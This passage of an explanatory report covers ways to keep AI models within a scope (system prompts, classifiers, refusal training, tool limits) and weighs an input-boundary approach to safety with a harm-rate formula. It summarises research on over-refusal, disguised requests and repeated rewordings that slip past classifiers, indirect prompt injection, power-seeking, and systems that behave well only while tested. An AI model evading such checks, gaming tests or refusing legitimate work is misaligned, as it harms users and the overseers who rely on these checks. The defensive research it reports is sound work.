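An earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that an even higher share of 9- to 12-year-olds, 58%, had used chatbots. The difference may be because the earlier survey also covered schoolwork, while the later one covered free time. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* that most children say they use chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

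Some of this use is allowed. Google, for example, lets parents give children under 13 supervised access to its Gemini chatbot, and some learning apps include AI tutors. The headline figures don't separate supervised use from the rest, so they may overstate how many children ignored a limit.

A company could ask users for their date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. People can also use ChatGPT, the AI product that children named most often, without signing up, so there may be no date of birth to check. Requiring an identity document would keep more children out, but every adult would have to provide one too.

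### Instructions placed before the conversation

A company that builds on a model usually writes a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. The prompt can describe the assistant's job and tell it to decline all other requests. This takes almost no effort, but the model has to interpret the instructions and may not follow them.

Early results were poor. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) told a small model, Mistral 7B, to do only certain language tasks, such as summarising text and judging whether a review was positive. The model refused only 70% of maths and programming requests and 42% of other off-task requests. It also refused 10% of the tasks it was supposed to do.

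Larger models do better, at least when an off-topic request looks off-topic. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with examples. The researchers asked each assistant 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. They also had a model rewrite the exam questions to resemble the assistant's normal work without changing the information requested.

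| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-5 refused almost every plain exam question but let through more than a third of the disguised ones. Mistral refused more of the disguised questions, but it also refused about a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

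All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models may do better. People can also run into this weakness without trying to disguise a request. For example, a traveller might ask a flight-booking assistant whether it is safe to fly with a heart condition. This is a medical question related to travel, and the system prompt may not settle whether the assistant should answer it.

A model can also become less likely to stay within its limits during a conversation. Lei and colleagues retested a human resources assistant after it had answered one disguised off-topic question. With Llama-3.3, the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. With Mistral, it barely changed, so a company can't assume either result for its own model.

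Research on other kinds of instruction has had similar results. In *StateWise* (2026), a small Llama model followed 89% of the constraints in force in its first reply and 65% in its eighth. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) also found in *SEQUOR* that models struggle to follow users' instructions in long conversations. These experiments tested instructions that users gave or changed during the conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about a fixed scope in a system prompt.

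One remedy is to remind the model of its system prompt after each user message. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of the questions within its scope. But the same reminder cut a smaller Gemini model's acceptance of in-scope questions from 97% to 57%. A company that tested only refusals would have missed this drop and judged the reminder a success on both Llama-3.3 and the Gemini model, 2.5 Flash-Lite.

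### A separate classifier on requests

A company can also screen requests with a classifier, a program that reads each request and decides whether to pass it to the model. The company can update the classifier without retraining the model. Running a classifier on the model's answers can catch some of what the first check missed.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, showed how to build a guardrail against off-topic requests before a product has any users. They used GPT-4o to generate system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each, and trained a classifier on these examples. The classifier receives the system prompt and the user's request, and estimates whether the request is off-topic for that prompt.

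On 17,201 held-out invented pairs, their best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. A simpler method, which measured how similar the request was to the system prompt, missed 58% of the off-topic requests.

Chua and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful requests from three other datasets. They paired these with narrow system prompts, so nearly all of them should have counted as off-topic. The classifier that had caught 99% of the invented requests caught only 74% to 83% of these, while the other, which had done slightly worse on the invented requests, caught 86% to 99%. High scores on invented data are therefore a poor guide to which classifier will work best in use.

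This method also needs a reasonably narrow scope. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt invites users to chat about anything. Such a classifier suits a bank's assistant much better than a general chatbot.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

Uber uses a more recent system that checks both requests and answers. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of describing an assistant's purpose to the system's classifier, using assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The hardest off-topic requests were those that would be normal for another of the assistants, such as asking the travel assistant to make a bank transfer.

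| What the classifier received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted uses | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden uses | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden uses did badly because nobody can list everything a travel assistant shouldn't do. Permissive definitions of a car's domain have the same problem. But a restrictive definition helps a classifier more than it helped the car on the foam-covered road, because the classifier reads the whole request and can detect that it matches nothing on the list of permitted uses.

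The revised list's results may slightly overstate its performance, because Pal and colleagues improved its wording by studying mistakes on the same benchmark. They also report a check on separate messages, however. The gap between 14.5% and 83.3% appeared before any revision.

The error rates also depend on which messages the company counts as legitimate. Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to book a flight and write a birthday poem. Pal and colleagues found that their classifier blocked 92% of such mixed messages, so most customers who sent one would get neither the booking nor the poem. If the company counts these messages as legitimate, the share of legitimate messages that the classifier blocks rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

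Wrongly blocking even 3.6% of legitimate requests is a lot when most users stay on topic. If one request in a hundred were out of scope, about four in five blocked requests would be legitimate at the benchmark's error rates, because legitimate requests would far outnumber out-of-scope ones. Most alarms from an accurate road monitor can be false for the same reason.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the system wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. Before a new list takes effect, Uber runs it on a sample of live traffic without blocking anything and studies where its decisions differ from the current list's. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long for the classifier. If most of those prompts are legitimate, the reported rate of under 1% for wrongly blocked messages can't include them.

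### Classifiers that refuse too much

A classifier can look safe because it rejects nearly everything. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 downloadable models could send questions about law, finance and healthcare to the right service and reject all others. Llama 3.2 (3B) rejected 99.97% of out-of-scope questions but sent only 18% of valid questions to the right service.

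The best model, Gemma 3 (27B), rejected 97% of out-of-scope questions and handled 95% of valid ones correctly, so the task was possible. Šléher and colleagues think that many small models recognised the subject but failed to answer with one of the permitted labels. Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of valid questions that Granite 4 Tiny handled correctly from 37% to 95%, but its rejection of out-of-scope questions fell from almost 100% to 67%.

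Wrongful refusals are especially likely when only part of a topic is off limits. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should refuse to write political propaganda but still answer other political questions. A classifier that flags political words would block a student's question about how propaganda works.

*Carolina Guide* (2026), a university assistant, has a partial remedy for wrongly rejected questions. When it rejects a question as out of scope, it searches the university's policies for related material and offers permitted versions of the question as clickable options. A student whose valid question contained a forbidden word can then continue with one click, but only if the search found what the student meant.

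### Training a model to decline

A developer can train the model itself to decline tasks outside its scope instead of relying on a separate program. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The results below are for the same permitted language tasks as before. The training data for the trained methods included examples of maths and programming requests to refuse, but none of the other off-task requests.

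| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Maths and programming refused | Other off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Training on example answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Training on examples almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but the model learned to refuse maths and programming rather than everything outside its job. It refused other off-task requests less often than with the system prompt alone. In a second experiment, where maths and programming were the permitted tasks, it refused 52% of the other off-task requests, compared with 28% with the prompt alone.

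Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of forbidden requests so that it can no longer produce a proper answer. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity without changing the model. Both methods handled unfamiliar requests much better. The probe's rate of wrongful refusals was 19%, which would annoy many users, although it was only 4% in the second experiment.

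Yunis and colleagues found that training on examples worked better when the examples covered more kinds of forbidden task. A developer who wants broad refusals therefore has to think of a wide range of possible requests. This is easier than listing them all, but an unusual request can still get through.

The amount of data needed is less clear. Yunis and colleagues reported that most of their methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studied models that read images as well as text, found training on 200 examples unreliable. Directly adjusting the model's internal activity did better in 41 of 48 comparisons. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer should not count on a few hundred examples being enough.

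### Fixed forms and menus

A narrower interface prevents people from entering most requests, which removes the need to judge them. Suppose a university replaces its policy assistant's text box with three menus listing ten subjects, four kinds of student and five kinds of question. Students can then make 200 possible requests (10 × 4 × 5), and staff can check the answer to every one before students use the assistant.

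However, students can't ask anything the university didn't anticipate. Someone who is changing degree while on medical leave may find that no combination fits. If the university adds an "anything else" box for such cases, it needs a classifier or a person to handle what students type there.

A form limits what the user enters but not what the model reads, so the university's assistant may still search hundreds of policy documents, some of them out of date.

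### Limits on tools

The company can also limit what an agent can do. Under a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that sorts email might be able to read messages and write drafts but not send them.

A limit on tools is much firmer than an instruction. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models worked as agents on 30 tasks with instructions to stay within a stated scope. They stayed within it in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because an audit found that the model judging the runs reported too many violations. Even so, a company that would be harmed by a single violation should remove the tool or restrict what it accepts.

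Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose applying least privilege inside the model too. Companies usually give all users the same model with the same abilities, whatever they ask for. Rauba and colleagues would instead restrict how much of the model's internal computation each request can use, so that an operator can suppress a particular ability for some requests and restore it for others. They report that this does limited damage to other abilities, but the operator still needs a rule for deciding which requests get which abilities.

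Limits on tools restrict the agent's actions but not most of its inputs. If the email agent's owner types "Summarise this week's messages", the request is short, harmless and within scope. To answer it, though, the agent reads perhaps 200 messages that the owner did not choose and that anyone who knows the address could have sent.

### Inputs that agents gather

An operator can block a source of inputs by removing the tool that reads it. An agent without a browser or search tool won't read web pages directly. But an agent usually has to read something to be useful, and other people write much of it.

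| What the agent reads | Who can write it | A limit the operator could set | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often visitors who post comments | A list of permitted sites | A permitted page that changes overnight |
| Emails and chat messages | Anyone who can contact the user | Only known senders | A colleague who forwards a stranger's message |
| Shared files | Anyone with permission to edit them | Files in one folder | A wrong figure in an approved file |
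| Results from other software | The other program and its sources | A fixed format, such as a date and an amount | The right format with the wrong amount |

These limits resemble Ford's geofence, which controlled where the car could drive hands-free but not whether another vehicle had stopped in the lane. If a supplier accidentally types €9,500 instead of €950 on an invoice, an agent allowed to pay that supplier may pay ten times too much. A cap of €1,000 per payment would block that payment, but not one of €990 for an invoice that should have been €99.

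The material can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, even though it didn't come from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Someone may have written the text to misdirect agents, or the model may misread an ordinary sentence, such as a note telling a colleague to delete old files. If the agent has no tool for deleting files, the files are safe, but the agent may still give the user a misleading summary, and the user may act on it.

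A classifier on the user's request can't detect indirect prompt injection, because the request itself is harmless. Uber's system also checks the final answer, which might catch a bad result, but it doesn't inspect the agent's actions in between. Pal and colleagues excluded indirect prompt injection from their evaluation, so their low error rates don't apply to it. They plan to extend the system to check the agent's use of tools before each action.

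Pal and colleagues also describe defences designed for this problem. One, Task Shield, checks whether each step serves the user's task. Another, CaMeL, separates the agent's plan from the material the agent reads, so that untrusted text cannot change the plan. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the supplier, text in the invoice should not be able to add a third step. The invoice can still supply the wrong amount, because the agent gets the amount from it.

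Software can also screen material before the model reads it. In the design by Xu and colleagues, software gives the model only documents and other data that satisfy the current rules. It then checks the model's answer against the same rules, and a person looks for problems the rules missed. The person can then add a rule and rerun the case. Such screening can easily exclude documents a user has no right to see, but excluding false statements is much harder because the software would have to determine which statements are true.

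### When anyone can download the model

All of these limits except training depend on who controls the system around the model. When a developer runs the model on its own computers, every request passes through software the developer chose. Some developers instead publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

| Limit | What happens after someone downloads the weights |
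|---|---|
| Terms of use | The licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer usually can't see how people use their copies |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the copy writes it |
| Classifier | It is a separate program, which the person running the copy can leave out |
| Forms and tools | The person running the copy decides what to offer |
| Training to decline | It comes with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it |

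Training therefore matters more for a downloadable model, but it isn't a permanent barrier, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to add or remove refusals. Yunis and colleagues used fairly small training sets to change what downloadable models would refuse. They added refusals and did not test how easily someone could remove them.

A developer that releases a model for download also loses the ability to correct mistakes in every copy at once. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company restricted its whole fleet the same day. A developer that discovers a dangerous gap in a downloaded model can publish a better version, but it can't make people install it or delete the old one.

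Downloadable weights can also make limits easier to enforce, if the organisation running the model wants to. Uber built its classifier on a downloadable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because models on outside companies' servers could not consistently respond within a tenth of a second. With its own copy, Uber could control the hardware and adjust the software for speed. A hospital could likewise keep patients' notes on its own computers and know that nobody will replace the model without warning.

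The hospital's doctors would still face limits they could not switch off, because the hospital would control the system. Someone who runs the same model at home controls the system they use, so they can remove any limit outside the weights at any time.

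## How far safety can depend on an input boundary

Even when an operator keeps a model's limits in place, some requests get past them. A boundary with gaps can still be worth having, but its value depends on how much time the system spends outside its domain and how much more dangerous the system is there.

### What a small leak costs

Let *q* be the share of operating time outside the domain, *r*_in the rate of harm inside it and *r*_out the rate outside. The overall rate is

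*R* = (1 − *q*)·*r*_in + *q*·*r*_out

Suppose a car causes one serious injury per million hours inside its domain and one per thousand hours outside it. If it spends 1% of its time outside, it causes about 11 serious injuries per million hours (0.99 + 10), about eleven times the rate inside the domain. The table shows how the overall rate changes when the maker improves one of these numbers.

| Share of time outside | Injuries per million hours inside | Injuries per million hours outside | Overall |
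|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 1.1 |

If the car never hurt anyone inside its domain, injuries would fall by only 9%. Halving the time it spends outside would cut them by 45%. Time outside adds no more than *r*_in to the overall injury rate only if *q* is at most *r*_in/*r*_out, which is 0.1% here. For a car driven an hour a day, that is about 22 minutes a year, and one trip in a snowstorm could take that long.

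These results depend on the thousandfold gap between the two rates. If driving outside the domain were only ten times as dangerous as driving inside it, spending 1% of the time outside would raise the overall rate by 9%, and the maker should start by reducing the rate inside the domain.

No maker can count on *q* being zero. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on safety cases for automated vehicles, calls domain exits "inevitable when operating in an open context". The harm that follows depends partly on whether the car detects the exit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a hypothetical car that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer bring itself to a safe stop, so a safe outcome depends on luck if something then breaks.

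Suppose the car in the example detects that it is outside the domain during 95% of the time it spends there, and slows down enough in those periods to cut their injury rate from 1,000 per million hours to 10. The average rate outside the domain falls to about 60, and the overall rate falls from 11 to 1.6, even though the car still spends 1% of its time outside.

The maker has to measure the frequency and severity of failures separately. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models under increasing disturbance and recorded the level at which their planned paths first went too far wrong. The models tolerated similar disturbance when passing and at stop signals, but their failures were mild when passing and severe at stop signals. The paper therefore proposes listing a threshold and a severity rate for each situation in the domain.

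### Every possible input, or only those that arrive

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) applies a similar idea to much more capable future systems that can plan and that understand how gaining power would help them reach their objectives. He calls a system "fully aligned" if its objectives never lead to unintended behaviour on any physically possible input, and "practically aligned" if they never do so on the inputs it will actually receive.

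One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends power to only one town during certain storms. By his definitions, the system is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if no such storm ever comes and it has no other flaw. If the operator installs the same software in a stormier region, it may no longer be practically aligned.

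Carlsmith is concerned with a system's objectives, not its skill. He would not call a trading program misaligned if it tries to make money but misjudges a share price. An operational design domain mostly guards against mistakes of that kind. Still, his plan for safety has the same two parts as a car's domain. Designers make the system safe on some set of inputs *X*, then they and others keep its inputs within *X*. The larger *X* is, the less they have to rely on controlling inputs.

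He accepts that practical alignment is what ultimately matters. But he considers it a "red flag" if a system would harm people or seize power given some possible input, because its safety then depends on predicting or controlling its inputs. Full alignment doesn't require the system to handle every input well. A system could shut down or ask a person when it receives an input its designers did not intend, much as a Level 4 car stops at the edge of its domain. It would have to recognise such inputs, just as the car has to recognise when it is leaving its domain.

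### Controlling a system's circumstances

Designers can also limit what a system is able to do and what it has reason to do. Carlsmith compares this with hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own income. The employer pays Bob for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This works unless Bob is good enough at hacking to get into the account. Controls on an AI system therefore have to improve as its abilities do.

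Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls an input dangerous if it gives the system a real opportunity to act against the people in charge and succeed. The system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will meet, but nobody can safely test it on them, because a failure might be irreversible. Testing also gets harder as systems become more capable, because fewer inputs are safe to test. For example, a system with strong hacking skills might be dangerous to run on a computer with ordinary security.

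*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses the same standard to reach the more hopeful conclusion that an AI's motivations don't have to resemble a human's, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters.

Others disagree about how much this standard helps. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a forum post responding to Carlsmith, accepts that controlling a system's circumstances would make dangerous inputs less likely, but argues that these inputs could be so numerous and are so hard to classify that a misaligned system would probably meet one eventually. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubts that developers will have time to make alignment survive the move from training to the real world.

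Ben Garfinkel is more optimistic. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he imagines a system trained to avoid violence and not to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, and the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes uses a fire exit, but it remains non-violent. Its mistakes outside the training conditions are minor, so *r*_out is low.

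Carlsmith replied that this was a useful example and that a trained aversion to seeking power might work, but he was unsure whether the aversion would last as systems became more capable. None of these arguments measures *r*_out for such systems. But Garfinkel's example shows that a system can fail outside the tested inputs without failing catastrophically, and the forum post gives a good reason not to rely on the absence of dangerous inputs.

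### Users who look for gaps

The formula treats *q* as a fixed number. This suits a rain sensor better than a model's refusals, because some users search for wordings that get past the refusals. *Generalization and caution agenda* distinguishes such "adversarial" changes in inputs from more "natural" ones.

Suppose a classifier stops 99% of forbidden requests. If someone tries 100 different wordings, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that person then posts the successful wording online, *q* may rise sharply within a day.

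The operator could suspend an account after five blocked requests, which would reduce the chance of success to about 5% per account. But if the classifier also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, an honest user would lose their account after about 500 requests on average. Determined users could also open new accounts. The boundary works better against accidental misuse than against people trying to get past it.

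### Surroundings that change

Tests can also go out of date without anyone trying to defeat the system. *Context disaster* compares testing to drawing items from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A can support a statistical guarantee about barrel A but not about barrel B, though they still provide some evidence about B if the barrels are similar.

The hospital assistant should draft a summary only when all test results are back, but the software can't detect missing results from other hospitals. If the hospital starts taking more transfers, the share of drafts with missing results might rise from 0.1% to 1%. With the same relative harm rates as in the car example, the overall rate of harm would rise from 2 times the rate inside the boundary to 11 times, with no change to the model or the declared boundary.

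Safety also depends on the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives an example of two medical products that use the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one product answers immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A harm rate for one product therefore doesn't apply to the other, and a company that changes the instructions or tools around its model needs to test the product again.

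### Systems that change their own inputs

Carlsmith points out that a system's own actions can change the world it operates in, and so move it outside the conditions it was tested in. A car does this to some extent, as when it stops in a live lane and a queue soon forms behind it. An AI agent can do it much more, because its inputs may include files it wrote earlier and replies to messages it sent. If it copies a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, the error becomes part of its input for the next task.

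Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving its domain at each step, and stays outside for an average of *L* steps before something brings it back. It then spends a share

*q* = *L* ÷ (1,000 + *L*)

of its steps outside. If someone corrects it after ten steps, *q* is about 1%. If its own errors keep it outside for 1,000 steps, *q* is 50%. A tester who starts every test from clean files and checks only one step would measure the same 0.1% in both cases.

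The operator can limit the damage by restarting the agent regularly from records that a person has checked. With a restart every 20 steps, *q* would be about 1% even if the agent never recovered on its own. Restarting helps only if the records are correct, and it slows long tasks.

If an agent learns while it works, the harm rate inside the domain could change even if the inputs do not. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI doing new science must acquire new facts and skills, so its capabilities will change. Keeping the model's weights fixed makes such changes easier to control, but an agent can still gain abilities from notes it keeps or tools it discovers.

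### Pressure to widen the domain

A narrow domain also costs money. Waymo loses every freeway trip under California's ban, and a chatbot that declines most questions will lose customers to one that answers them.

Carlsmith illustrates the pressure by imagining that scientists have engineered chimpanzees to be cleverer than humans. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for small intellectual tasks. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine. Other people want their help to win elections or make a billion dollars. Each use may seem worth the risk, but together they expose the chimpanzees to opportunities that the laboratory was meant to exclude.

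Competition doesn't always have this effect. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market forces. He also cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had direct costs of about $20 billion. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* adds that companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent very large-scale failures. Soares is more pessimistic and expects some developers to release a risky system because they think a rival's would be worse. Carlsmith replied that he expected long delays before large-scale use, as with self-driving cars.

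The driving record contains evidence both against and for relying on an input boundary for safety. Ford allowed hands-free driving at speeds where its cars could not reliably brake for stopped vehicles, but California narrowed Waymo's operational design domain after repeated failures.

A company can also widen its domain without changing the system. Suppose the maker of the example car redefines its domain to include all the conditions it used to exclude. The share of time spent outside the domain falls from 1% to zero, and the injury rate inside it rises from 1 to 11 per million hours, but the overall rate stays at 11. A regulator who counted only domain exits would see a perfect record. The regulator should therefore ask for separate test results for the added conditions, because an average over the whole domain could hide poor results in them.

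### The case for relying on a boundary

Engineers routinely limit safety claims to certain conditions. Carlsmith notes, for example, that nobody expects an ordinary bridge to survive a nuclear attack. In driving, the operational design domain limits what a safety case and its tests have to cover, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*.

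*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) observes that language models accept texts so long that no organisation could test every possible one. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of just ten tokens. A developer might learn more by studying how the model works, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that no method can generally guarantee alignment across all relevant conditions.

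Some AI researchers already state the conditions their claims depend on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the system operating in a low-stakes setting and on its error rate staying steady, with further training during use. Neither claim holds in a high-stakes setting. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes a process close to writing an operational design domain, in which experts in a particular setting study what the developers know about a system, list what could go wrong there, and decide what the system should and should not do.

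A boundary is also more useful alongside other protections. In the earlier table, either reducing the time spent outside the boundary tenfold or making the system ten times safer there cuts the overall rate from 11 to 2. Doing both cuts it to 1.1. The gain will be smaller if the same inputs defeat both protections, as when a disguised request gets past the classifier and the model then complies with it.

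This defence is convincing when people can notice a failure and recover from it, but much weaker when one failure could be irreversible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that tiny failure rates add up over millions of uses, as rare hazards do across a large fleet of cars. That may be tolerable if the failures are poor summaries that somebody corrects, but not if one could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith argues that a building used to store a virus that could kill nearly everyone should withstand even a nuclear attack, though a bridge need not. For systems with comparable risks, limiting inputs cannot replace reliable behaviour on the inputs that might get through.

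### How well driving works as a model

Driving is a good model for a product with a narrow task, such as the hospital's summary button. In both cases, the maker can name the operating conditions, software can check some of them, and people may ignore the rest. Both also need evidence about what happens when the system operates outside those conditions and nothing detects it. Declining to write a summary is usually safer than stopping a car on a motorway. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of payments can be risky, as it is with the car.

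Driving is a worse model for a general chatbot. Both cars and chatbots can receive more inputs than anyone can test, but small changes in a road scene often call for similar driving. When a chatbot reads a patient's notes, an added "not" can reverse the correct answer. A general chatbot also has no single task that would help its maker decide which requests to exclude.

Even an acceptable request can lead to a harmful answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a model that must build a secure chat application without attacking any software. The model recognises a previously unknown flaw in a widely used code library and avoids it with an unusual workaround, which makes the application safer but may reveal where the flaw is. A limit on requests could prevent this only by excluding ordinary programming work.

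Driving is least useful as a model for a highly capable system with its own objectives. Aircraft and rockets don't try to appear safer than they are, as Carlsmith points out, but such a system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The measured harm rate would then be too low even inside the domain, so keeping the system there would not make it as safe as the tests suggested.
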